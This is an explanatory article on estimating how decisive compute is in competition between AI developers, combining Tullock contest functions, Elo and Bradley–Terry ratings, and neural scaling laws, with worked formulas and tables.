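# Inferring how decisive compute is in an AI race from scaling laws and Elo ratings

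## Contests, Elo ratings and training compute

The decisiveness of compute is how much a lead in computing power improves the odds of winning a competition between artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or between the companies and states that build them. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system or, where stated, to run it. The basic question is how likely a developer is to have the winning system if it has twice as much compute as another developer.

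Economists who study contests have a formula that can describe how decisive compute is in an AI race. It has one free parameter, and people who model AI races have mostly had to assume its value. It may be possible to estimate the parameter from the skill ratings that AI researchers publish for their systems, because a rating gap implies odds of winning and the compute is known for some of those systems. The argument also draws on research into how AI systems improve with scale.

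### Tullock's contest

A contest success function turns contestants' efforts into their probabilities of winning. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya compare it to the production functions of economics, which turn labour and machinery into goods. Unlike a production function, it outputs a probability, and each side's effort lowers the other's chance of winning. Economists have applied contest success functions to advertising, lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, sport and war.

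The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the spending of resources to win a favour such as a licence or a subsidy. If two contestants put in efforts x and y, the first wins with probability

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The formula is easier to read as odds. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote it as p/(1 − p) = (x/y)^r. The odds of winning equal the ratio of the efforts raised to the power r, the decisiveness exponent. A side that makes twice its rival's effort therefore has odds of 2^r, and one that makes ten times the effort has odds of 10^r.

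| r | Odds with twice the effort | Chance of winning with twice the effort | Chance of winning with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4:1 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 2:1 | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 4:1 | 80% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,024:1 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

At r = 1 the contest is a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* that Bitcoin mining works this way. Computers race to solve a puzzle, and a miner's chance of solving it first equals that miner's share of the computing power. The exponent is therefore known for one contest in compute, but Bitcoin mining is a poor guide to AI because the puzzle can only be solved by blind guessing, and every guess is equally likely to be right. As r falls towards zero, effort stops mattering and the contest becomes a coin toss. As r grows without limit, a contestant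 with even the slightest lead in effort becomes certain to win.

The exponent r also determines where extra effort most increases the chance of winning. Hirshleifer held one side's effort at 100 units and plotted the other side's chance of winning for several exponents. When r is 1 or less, each added unit raises that chance by less than the one before. When r is above 1, returns increase at first. At r = 3 the curve is steepest at about 79 units, where the weaker side's chance is one third, so a contestant who is somewhat behind gains the most from extra effort.

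Hirshleifer called r the "mass effect parameter", while He and colleagues call it the elasticity of effort. De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) give "technology parameter" as another name in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*. Jia and colleagues treat r as a measure of noise, where a low r means that luck matters much more than effort.

He and colleagues cite proofs by Skaperdas and by Clark and Riis that this formula is the only one to meet three conditions. A contestant's chance of winning must rise with its own effort and fall with its rivals', the odds between two contestants must not depend on a third, and multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor must leave every chance unchanged. The first condition is hard to dispute, but the third may be false for compute. It implies that a developer with twice its rival's compute has the same odds whether the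 two are training small models or enormous ones.

A contest that meets this last condition is a ratio-form contest. The main alternative is the difference-form contest, in which the odds depend on the absolute gap between efforts. Hirshleifer's version sets the odds at e^(k(x − y)), where k has the same role as r in Tullock's formula. With k = 0.02, efforts of 100 and 50 give odds of 2.7:1, while efforts of 200 and 100 give 7.4:1. Tullock's formula gives the same odds in both cases. A side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning a difference-form contest, but none in Tullock's.

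Models of an AI race are sensitive to decisiveness because, when a small lead nearly settles the race, skipping some safety work to move slightly faster can win everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states that trade safety against performance in a difference-form contest, and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates the effect in a model of three competing labs. In an illustrative calibration, the race ends in catastrophe with 75% probability. Halving the decisiveness lowers that to 49%, and doubling it raises it to 81%. Gan's decisiveness parameter applies to months of head start, not compute, and Gan chose its value to make the model's labs race as fast as the scenario assumed, rather than estimating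 it from an observed contest.

### Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths

Measuring decisiveness takes many contests between the same contestants, and games supply them. The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, is a skill score from which anyone can compute how two players should fare against each other. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

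A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. When there are no draws, the expected score is the probability of winning. A 400-point lead means expected odds of 10:1, and a 120-point lead means about 2:1.

In *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo et al., 2026), AI models designed simulated robots that try to push each other off a raised ring. The best robot from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned a rating of 1539, and the best from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 earned 1310. The 229-point gap implies odds of 10^(229/400), or about 3.7:1, in favor of the GPT-6 Astra robot, which gives it an expected score of 79%.

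Elo ratings are based on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each player a positive number, its Bradley–Terry strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength (Neumann and Gros, 2022, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*), so adding a fixed number of points to the rating multiplies the strength by a fixed factor.

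In the Bradley-Terry model, a player of strength s beats a player of strength t with probability s/(s + t). Tullock's formula has exactly the same form, with x^r and y^r in place of s and t. If a system's strength were proportional to its compute raised to some power r, games between systems would be a Tullock contest in compute, and the steepness of ratings plotted against compute would give r.

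There are two common ways to calculate ratings. The traditional one updates them after every game. A player who scores better than the formula predicted gains points in proportion to the difference, and the opponent loses the same number. AI leaderboards more often use all the results at once to find the ratings that make those results most probable. *ArtifactArena* works this way, and so does *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates language models from verdicts on pairs of their answers. Its scale is centred on 1500, but that number is arbitrary because predictions depend only on the differences between ratings.

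For the same reason, ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, measures a chess-playing neural network against a version of the chess engine Stockfish limited to a nominal strength of 2000, and warns that the resulting ratings are not on the scale used by the international chess federation or the website Lichess. This matters little for estimating r, because a slope depends only on rating differences within one pool.

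### Transitivity

A single number per player can work only if skill is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. The moves in rock-paper-scissors break this rule. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) report in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that the strategy game StarCraft II also breaks it to some extent.

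Elo requires something stronger than transitivity. The log-odds, or the natural logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, must add up along a chain of players. In the robot arena, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came third with 1223 points. Fable 5.1's lead over it implies odds of 1.65:1, so Astra's odds of 3.7:1 against Fable imply odds of 3.7 times 1.65, or about 6.2:1, against Gemini. Real players' results don't have to follow this rule. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games in which transitivity holds but additivity fails. For example, player 1 might beat each of the others 51% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 99% of the time. Player 1 is the best of the three, but if every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Elo scores rank player 2 first because it beats player 3 so often.

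Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including online chess, Go and human votes between language models on the website Chatbot Arena. For most of these, they estimated ratings from one part of the data and checked whether those ratings improved predictions for the rest, beyond what the model fitted to the rest captured. If the model were true, the ratings could not do so. They rejected the model in all eight cases. A rejection need not mean a large misfit, since the chess data alone hold more than eleven million games, enough to expose a very small one. In most of the sets, Elo and its close relatives also predicted results better than more flexible systems that allow for cycles.

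Work on AI judges supports the same conclusion. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare answers from different language models. Within a given trio of models, its preferences were inconsistent on about 4% to 8% of the instructions, most often when the three were close in quality. When its preferences were averaged over all instructions, the 20 models in the study formed no outright cycle, but their ranking changed depending on which model served as the common opponent.

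Inconsistencies of this kind matter less for a trend across dozens of systems than for any one comparison. Additivity is a more serious worry because the weakest and strongest systems in a study may rarely play each other, and the rating gap between them is then a sum of many small gaps.

### Compute and scaling laws

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up nearly all the work in a neural network. Neumann and Gros counted them for AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a board game by playing against itself. They multiplied the number of operations in one pass through the network by the number of positions the program examines before each move, and then by the number of moves it plays during training.

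Run-time compute is the compute a finished system uses to produce a move or an answer. It and training compute can substitute for each other. To get a near-perfect opponent for the board game Pentago, Neumann and Gros took their best trained agent, let it search ten times as long before each move, and added a database of perfect play for the earlier moves. Language models likewise use more run-time compute when they write out longer reasoning before they answer. A slope measured by varying training compute therefore may not match one measured by varying run-time compute.

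A scaling law is a regular relation between the resources that go into a system and how well it performs. The best-known ones concern language models. According to Neumann and Gros, Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, falls as a power of its training compute. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, the loss drops by 11% each time. The relation holds only if the developer also chooses a suitable model size and has enough data.

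However, a scaling law for loss does not by itself give a value for r, because loss is not a probability of winning. Neumann and Gros found that the network's loss poorly predicted how playing strength would grow in their board games. This is a reason to use ratings, which are calculated from who beat whom.

The letter r often has a different meaning in models of self-accelerating AI progress, in which AI systems take over the research that improves them. There it stands for the returns to research, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above 1 and AI does the research, progress can speed up even on a fixed stock of chips. Gan's model has a related quantity, the research elasticity, set at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. (In that paper, r is a discount rate.)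 The r in Tullock's formula, the decisiveness exponent, applies only when developers compete, whereas returns to research also apply to a developer with no rivals. High returns to research may widen the gap between two developers over the years, while Tullock's r determines the odds that follow from a given gap.

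## How logarithmic returns and logistic noise produce a ratio-form contest

If two assumptions hold, a system's Bradley–Terry strength is a power of its compute, and games between systems are therefore a Tullock contest. The first is that skill grows with the logarithm of compute, so every doubling adds the same amount. The second is that the luck in a game follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution.

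### From compute to odds

Suppose that a system with compute C has skill

s = a ln C

The slope a is the skill a system gains each time its compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. Doubling compute adds 0.69a, whether from one unit to two or from one million to two million.

In any one game, a system's performance is its skill, s, plus its luck, ε, which can be good or bad. System 1 wins if s1 + ε1 is greater than s2 + ε2, which means that its rival's advantage in luck, ε2 − ε1, is smaller than its own advantage in skill, s1 − s2.

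If the difference in luck is logistic with scale b, it falls below any number x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/b)). Setting x equal to the skill gap gives system 1's chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s1 − s2)/b))

The scale b measures how much luck varies from game to game. (The standard deviation of the difference in luck is about 1.8b.) Dividing p by 1 − p turns the chance into odds:

p/(1 − p) = e^((s1 − s2)/b)

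The skill gap is a ln C1 − a ln C2, which equals a ln(C1/C2). Substituting this into the odds gives

p/(1 − p) = e^((a/b) ln(C1/C2)) = (C1/C2)^(a/b)

This is Tullock's contest with r = a/b. Compute is decisive when skill rises steeply with it, or when luck varies little.

Before the substitution, the odds had the form of Hirshleifer's difference-form contest, with skill in place of effort and 1/b in place of k. Replacing skill with the logarithm of compute turns this into a ratio-form contest in compute, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Jia and colleagues also treat the two forms as equivalent up to a logarithmic transformation.

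The same noise can therefore produce either ratio-form or difference-form odds, depending on how effort becomes performance. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) models lobbying with an arbiter who compares noisy evidence for and against a proposed law, and the odds follow Tullock's formula. If evidence grew in direct proportion to effort, the model would produce the exponential, difference-form odds instead. Logarithmic returns also explain why a side that makes no effort can never win Tullock's contest. Its performance is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and no amount of luck can make up for that.

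Returns to compute are logarithmic only in certain units of skill, so the term doesn't imply that compute is a poor investment. Whichever system has the higher s + ε also has the higher e^(s + ε), so switching to the exponential scale changes no result. On that scale, skill is C^a, a power of compute, and performance is skill multiplied by a luck factor. *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions* (Jia, 2008) derives Tullock's formula from luck that follows an inverse exponential distribution, as this luck factor does when ε has the Gumbel distribution described below. The derivation needs only that some scale exists on which each doubling of compute adds the same amount of skill and luck always has the same spread. Wins and losses can show whether such a scale exists, but not which scale is the right one.

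### Why only the ratio of slope to noise matters

Match results reveal only the ratio a/b, not a and b separately. A slope of 2 with a noise scale of 1 produces the same odds as a slope of 20 with a noise scale of 10. Bierlaire makes the same point about statistical models of choice in *Derivation of the logit model*, where the data identify only the product of the coefficients and a scale parameter, equal to 1/b here. Analysts usually set the scale parameter to 1 and estimate the coefficients, but Bierlaire warns that the parameter still exists and matters when someone applies the model in a specific context.

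Suppose one system has twice the compute of another and wins two thirds of their games, so that r is 1. If they play best-of-three matches instead, the stronger system wins 74% of the matches. Its odds rise from 2:1 to 2.9:1, so r rises to about 1.5. This happens because a longer match averages out some of the luck, not because either system has become more skilled. The exponent r therefore measures how decisive compute is in a particular kind of contest, and it would be lower in a noisier contest between the same systems.

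### Reading the exponent from an Elo slope

The Elo scale avoids the problem of separating slope from noise because it measures skill in units of noise. A lead of D points means expected odds of 10^(D/400), or e^(D/173.7), so the noise scale b is always 173.7 points. In games where luck plays a larger part, players' ratings lie closer together, but b stays the same.

Suppose that ratings rise by K points for each tenfold increase in compute. System 1's lead is then K log10(C1/C2) points, and its odds are

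10^((K/400) log10(C1/C2)) = (C1/C2)^(K/400)

The conversion is therefore

r = (Elo points per tenfold increase in compute) / 400

A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the same line rises by 0.301K points per doubling. This gives a second version:

r = (Elo points per doubling of compute) / 120.4

Neumann and Gros stated this relationship for AI systems in 2022. In their notation, if a player's rating is c times the base-10 logarithm of some resource X, then its playing strength is proportional to X^α, where α = c/400. They write the expected score of player i against player j as

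E = 1 / (1 + (X_j/X_i)^α)

Multiplying the top and bottom by X_i^α gives X_i^α / (X_i^α + X_j^α), which is Tullock's formula with α in place of r. The resource can be compute, training data or neural network parameters, each with its own exponent. Neumann and Gros add that scaling laws in game-playing systems sometimes went unnoticed because a power law in strength appears as a logarithmic trend in Elo ratings.

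The table converts a range of slopes into exponents and chances of winning, assuming that there are no draws.

| Elo points per doubling | Elo points per tenfold | r | Chance of winning with 2x compute | With 10x compute | With 100x compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66 | 0.17 | 53% | 59% | 68% |
| 40 | 133 | 0.33 | 56% | 68% | 82% |
| 66 | 219 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 93% |
| 120 | 399 | 1.00 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
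| 150 | 498 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% |

The differences are larger in how much compute a contestant needs for a 90% chance of winning. It needs about 6 times its rival's compute at 150 Elo points per doubling, 9 times at 120, 55 times at 66, 750 times at 40, and more than half a million times at 20.

### From match results to an exponent

A match between two systems is enough for a rough estimate of r, without any ratings. Taking logarithms of both sides of Tullock's formula gives

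r = ln(wins/losses) / ln(C1/C2)

Neumann and Gros describe Andy Jones's 2021 experiments with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. That is two wins for every loss, so r = ln 2 / ln 2 = 1. Calculating r from Elo ratings gives the same answer. Odds of 2:1 correspond to a lead of 400 log10(2), or 120.4 points, for one doubling of compute, so r = 120.4/120.4 = 1.

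The estimate of the exponent r is sensitive to small errors in the win rate. Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's ratings. An agent with double the compute would then win 71% of games instead of 67%. It takes many games to distinguish the two. If the larger agent won 200 games out of 300, the 95% confidence interval for r would run from about 0.65 to 1.35.

Up to a point, a larger compute gap gives a more precise estimate of r from the same number of games. If r is 1 and one agent has ten times the other's compute, it should win about 273 games out of 300, and the interval for r narrows to between 0.83 and 1.17. With a hundredfold gap, the weaker agent should win only about three games, and the interval widens again because the estimate depends so heavily on those three. Matches with odds of about 11:1 are the most informative. Fitting a line to the ratings of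 many systems also tests whether r is the same across the whole range of compute, which a single match can't do.

### More than two contestants

An AI race may have several serious contestants, and the odds between each pair don't by themselves determine each contestant's chance of coming first. The usual extension draws each contestant's luck independently from a Gumbel distribution with scale b, so the luck falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/b)). This distribution has a long tail of very good luck and a short tail of bad luck. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is exactly logistic, so the result for two contestants still holds.

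Bierlaire extends it to any number by treating a contestant's rivals as one opponent. Contestant 1 comes first if it beats the best of the others. When luck is Gumbel, the best of several performances also has a Gumbel distribution with the same scale, centered on

b ln(e^(s2/b) + e^(s3/b) + … + e^(sn/b))

The rivals together are therefore equivalent to a single opponent whose Bradley–Terry strength is the sum of theirs. Applying the two-contestant formula and substituting s = a ln C gives

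p1 = C1^r / (C1^r + C2^r + … + Cn^r)

This is Tullock's formula for n contestants. Economists call the version written in terms of skill the multinomial logit. It is usually associated with Daniel McFadden, who described how to use it to study people's choices in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). His *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* credits the psychologist Duncan Luce with proposing the model.

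If four developers have 4, 2, 1 and 1 units of compute and r = 1, each one's chance of coming first equals its share of the total, so the leader's chance is 50%. Against only the developer with 2 units, it would be 67%. In the four-way race, the leader's chance rises to 73% at r = 2 and falls to 37% at r = 0.5.

The exponent r also determines how the leader's chance of winning changes when rivals pool their compute. Suppose a leader with 2 units faces two rivals with 1 unit each. At r = 1, the leader's chance is 50% whether or not the rivals pool. At r = 2, pooling cuts it from 67% to 50%, while at r = 0.5, pooling raises it from 41% to 50%. More generally, Yu (2026) proves in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* that, under standard conditions, if moving effort from one contestant to another never affects anyone else's chances, then effort must enter the formula linearly, as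 it does at r = 1.

Gumbel luck is natural to expect when contestants search for good ideas. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) describes a model by Fullerton and McAfee in which each contestant draws ideas at random and enters the best one. Every draw is equally likely to be the best overall, so a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the draws. If the number of draws is proportional to compute, r is exactly 1, regardless of how good the typical idea is. If a larger developer's draws partly duplicated one another, r would be below 1. It would be above 1 only if compute improved the quality of the ideas as well as increasing their number.

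Patent races lead to the same formula. If each firm's breakthrough arrives at random, at a steady rate proportional to its effort raised to the power r, Tullock's formula with that r gives the firm's chance of being first.

However, a pairwise exponent doesn't determine the odds in a contest among more than two, because different kinds of luck can produce the same logistic differences between pairs. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (Carson, Sun and Sun, 2024) compares Gumbel luck with its mirror image, which has a long tail of bad luck instead of good. With two options, the models are identical. In an example with five, the best option wins 43.7% of the time under Gumbel luck and 52.7% under the mirror image, while the worst wins 7.6% and 3.2% of the time, respectively. If r were 1, the skill gaps in this example would correspond to a leader with 1.6 times the compute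 of the runner-up and 5.8 times that of the last contestant. A leader in compute is therefore safer when luck consists mostly of occasional failures rather than occasional breakthroughs, even if every pairwise match has the same odds.

Contestants' luck may also be correlated. In McFadden's example of choosing a home, two homes in the same community share features the analyst can't observe. Similarly, two AI developers might bet on the same training method. In McFadden's model, an index σ between 0 and 1 measures how similar two options are. Suppose three contestants have equal skill and two of them share their luck. As σ rises from 0 towards 1, the third contestant's chance of winning rises from one third to one half, because its two rivals increasingly succeed or fail together.

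Between the two similar contestants, the exponent becomes r/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, compute is twice as decisive between them as between unrelated contestants, because their shared luck cancels out. Matches between systems with similar designs may therefore overstate how decisive compute is between developers who take different approaches.

### What the result assumes

An Elo slope divided by 400 gives the decisiveness exponent of compute in a race if all of these conditions hold:

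1. Every doubling of compute adds the same amount of skill. If the gains shrink as systems grow, a slope measured on small systems is too high for large ones.

2. Luck is logistic and has the same spread for every pair of contestants. If stronger systems play more consistently, a given skill gap produces more lopsided results among them than among weak systems.

3. Skill is transitive and log-odds are additive, as Elo ratings require.

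4. Every contestant turns compute into skill equally well. Yu's formula allows for differences by giving each contestant a weight, which multiplies its odds but leaves r unchanged. A weight can also be expressed as effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by how efficiently a developer's methods use it. The estimate of r goes wrong when efficiency and compute rise together. If newer systems have ten times the compute of older ones and methods three times as efficient, their effective compute is 30 times higher, and a slope plotted against compute alone overstates r by 48%.

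5. No contestant has a headstart, which is Yu's term for a chance of winning that requires no effort. If r is 1 and two contestants each have a headstart worth one unit, efforts of 2 and 1 give odds of 3:2, while efforts of 200 and 100 give almost 2:1. The apparent exponent rises from 0.58 to 0.99, although r hasn't changed.

6. Every game ends in a win or a loss, and no contestant is close to a ceiling such as perfect play. Draws can pull a stronger system's score towards 50%. Near a ceiling, extra compute can no longer show up in the results.

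7. Where there are more than two contestants, each one's luck is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution.

8. The contest of interest has the same ratio of slope to noise as the contest that supplied the ratings. A perfect estimate of r for Hex is still an estimate for Hex. Developers compete over months or years, for customers, discoveries or military advantage, and both the value of extra compute and the role of luck may be different there.

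## What happens to the exponent when returns or noise take another form

Tullock's formula has a constant exponent only if skill grows with the logarithm of compute and luck follows a logistic distribution. Otherwise, the advantage from a given compute ratio can change as systems grow, or the exponent can change as the gap between contestants widens.

### The local exponent

The local exponent is the percentage change in a contestant's odds of winning when its compute rises by one percent and its rival's stays the same:

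r(C) = d ln(odds) / d ln C

With logistic luck, the log-odds are the skill gap divided by the noise scale b. The local exponent is therefore the slope of skill against the logarithm of compute, in units of noise:

r(C) = (1/b) × ds/d ln C

The local exponent is the slope at one point of a plot of Elo ratings against the logarithm of compute, measured in rating points per tenfold increase in compute and divided by 400. If the plot is a straight line, the local exponent is the same everywhere and equals the decisiveness exponent r.

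A match between two systems measures only the average of the local exponent across the gap between them. If the local exponent is 1.5 at the weaker system's compute and falls steadily to 0.5 at the stronger system's, the odds are the same as if it were 1 throughout.

### Linear, power-law and saturating returns

If skill is proportional to compute, so that s = aC, the local exponent is (a/b)C, which grows in proportion to compute. This is Hirshleifer's difference-form contest with k = a/b, in which each side's chance of winning depends only on the absolute gap in compute.

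Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, compares difference-form and ratio-form contests using three battles: two fighters against one, 1,001 against 1,000, and 2,000 against 1,000. If two fighters have odds of 2:1 against one, then in a difference-form contest the side with 1,001 also has odds of 2:1, because it too has one extra fighter, and the side with 2,000 has odds of 2^1000:1. In a ratio-form contest with r = 1, the side with 1,001 has odds of 1.001:1 and the side with 2,000 has odds of 2:1.

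Returns that grow as a small power of compute lie between these cases. If s = aC^θ, the local exponent is (aθ/b)C^θ. With θ = 0.1, the exponent rises by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute and roughly doubles with each thousandfold increase. A researcher whose systems spanned only a factor of ten in compute could easily mistake the exponent for a constant.

Skill might instead approach a maximum S, following s = S − BC^(−α). The local exponent is then (αB/b)C^(−α), which falls towards zero as compute grows. The table shows the odds for a contestant with twice its rival's compute. In every row, the local exponent is 1 at one unit of compute.

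| How skill grows | Rival has 1 unit | Rival has 100 units | Rival has 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| Linear | 2.7:1 | about 10^43:1 | about 10^4343:1 |
| Small power (θ = 0.1) | 2.0:1 | 3.1:1 | 6.1:1 |
| Saturating (α = 0.18) | 1.9:1 | 1.3:1 | 1.1:1 |

Some curves are flat at first, then rise, then flatten again. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) discusses such a curve for reinforcement learning, in which a language model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The reward rises from a starting level to a plateau in proportion to 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^γ), where C_mid is the compute at which the reward is halfway between the two. The slope is largest near the middle and small at both ends, so runs measured very early or very late give low and unreliable estimates of the slope.

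If Elo ratings followed this curve with γ = 1 and a total rise of 800 points, the local exponent would be 1.15 at the midpoint, 0.38 at ten times or a tenth of the midpoint compute, and 0.05 at a hundred times or a hundredth of it. A developer with twice its rival's compute would have odds of 2.2:1 if the pair straddled the midpoint, but only 1.02:1 if they had 200 and 100 times the midpoint compute. The ratings of Jones's Hex agents level off in this way as the agents approach perfect play.

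The local exponent can be negative. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents of increasing size on the board games Oware and Checkers. Ratings rose with network size and then fell. The larger networks had become better at judging late positions, which are unusually common in these games, but worse at judging the early positions that matter more. Perfect play does not explain the fall, since Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings.

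An S-shaped curve in test scores is weaker evidence of a changing exponent, because a score can't exceed 100% however skilled the system is. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the best scores that language models attain at each level of training compute, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. If such a curve runs from 0 to 100%, the log-odds of a correct answer rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so the exponent for answering correctly is constant. If the curve levels off below 100%, the exponent falls to zero. They found that some tasks soon reach a stable ceiling, while the ceiling in mathematics rose as newer models came out.

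### Language-model loss as a measure of skill

The best-known scaling laws for language models have the form

L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L is the model's loss and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain how it follows from a law with two terms, one that shrinks as the model gets more parameters and one that shrinks as it gets more data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so if the developer divides each budget between them in the best way, the loss above the floor is a single power of compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local empirical model, since its slope differs between experiments.

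*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the data that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and obtains a loss floor of 1.82 and an exponent α of about 0.18. Under this fit, the loss would be 2.14 for a model trained with 10^22 operations, 1.96 with 10^24 and 1.88 with 10^26. A more flexible method gives an exponent of 0.16.

Whether these returns are diminishing depends on how loss translates into skill. If skill is −L, the first hundredfold increase in compute adds 0.18 and the second adds only 0.08. The local exponent is (αA/b)C^(−α), as in the saturating case above, and it falls by about a third with every tenfold increase. But if skill is the negative logarithm of the loss above the floor, then

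s = −ln(L − L∞) = −ln A + α ln C

Each hundredfold increase now adds the same 0.82, and the local exponent is constant at α/b. The same losses therefore fit either a ratio-form contest or one in which a compute lead gradually stops mattering. Even if the exponent is constant, the decisiveness exponent r depends on b as well as α. With α = 0.18, r would be 1 if b were 0.18 and 0.5 if b were 0.36, and b can't be inferred from loss measurements.

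Test scores give some indication of how loss relates to performance. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which studies models trained on several languages, compares five transformations of loss as predictors of test scores. The best was e^(−L), which explained between 84% and 99.6% of the variation in scores on six English-language tests. Since e^(−L) can never exceed e^(−L∞), using it as skill would make the local exponent shrink to zero. This is weak evidence against a constant exponent, because none of the five transformations subtracted the floor L∞ from the loss, and a test score is not on the log-odds scale that determines wins.

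Subtracting the floor is difficult because it requires a very accurate estimate. In the example above, the loss above the floor is only 0.14 at 10^24 operations and 0.06 at 10^26. An estimate of the floor that was 0.03 too low would change the apparent exponent between those two points from 0.18 to 0.13, and one that was 0.03 too high would change it to 0.27. Leaving the floor out altogether is worse; *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that doing so changed the exponent for model size almost twofold in the Pythia family of models.

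Poor tuning can also distort the curve. Lourie and colleagues trained small models with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four or 16 combinations at each size, but with 256 they got an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers tune every size with equal effort, the small models will tend to fall further short of their best loss, which makes the returns to compute look steeper than they are.

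Another problem is that rival developers use different training data. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they are trained on the same data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks. A developer could therefore have a model with lower loss than a rival's but weaker capabilities.

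### Normal luck

Economists who study promotion tournaments within firms often assume that luck follows a normal distribution. Jia and colleagues call the result the probit form. If skill is still logarithmic and the difference in luck has standard deviation σ, the chance of winning is

p = Φ((a/σ) ln(C1/C2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Only the ratio of compute matters, as in Tullock's contest, but the odds are no longer a power of that ratio. Large upsets are rarer because the normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic.

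To compare the two, suppose both give 2:1 odds to a contestant with twice its rival's compute. This requires r = 1 in the logistic case and a/σ = 0.62 in the other.

| Compute ratio | Odds with logistic luck | Odds with normal luck | Weaker side's chance, logistic | Weaker side's chance, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2:1 | 2:1 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 10:1 | 12:1 | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 100:1 | 470:1 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

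If luck is normal rather than logistic, the local exponent rises with the compute gap between developers. It is 0.99 when they have equal compute, 1.26 when one has ten times as much as the other, and 1.96 when one has a hundred times as much. The choice between normal and logistic luck makes little difference to the odds for developers within a factor of ten of each other. It matters more when someone extrapolates from close matches to a hundredfold lead, where the logistic formula would overstate the weaker side's chances almost fivefold.

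Luck can also have fatter tails than the logistic distribution. Suppose r is 1, but a malfunction turns one game in 50 into a coin toss. A hundredfold lead then gives odds of about 50:1 instead of 100:1, and no lead gives odds above 99:1.

### The case for each form

Hirshleifer gave three arguments for the difference form, mostly drawn from war. The first is that a side that commits no resources need not lose everything. A nation that surrenders may still keep something, because the victor has to spend resources to find and carry off the spoils.

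His second argument was that an army gains most from extra force when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. In the difference form, the chance of winning rises fastest when the sides are equal, whereas in the ratio form it rises fastest while the army is still smaller than the enemy's. Trevor Dupuy's study of Second World War battles between Allied and German forces put the steepest point close to equality. Dupuy attributed the remaining discrepancy to German units being more effective.

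The ratio form rules out peace, because if neither side spends anything, each has a 50% chance of winning, and either could raise its chance to 100% by spending the smallest possible amount. In the difference form, spending a tiny amount raises the chance only slightly. Hirshleifer showed that with k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither has a reason to start spending. If one side instead values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but keeps a 6.7% chance of winning.

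Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to hold in near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form fit better when the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the winner tires.

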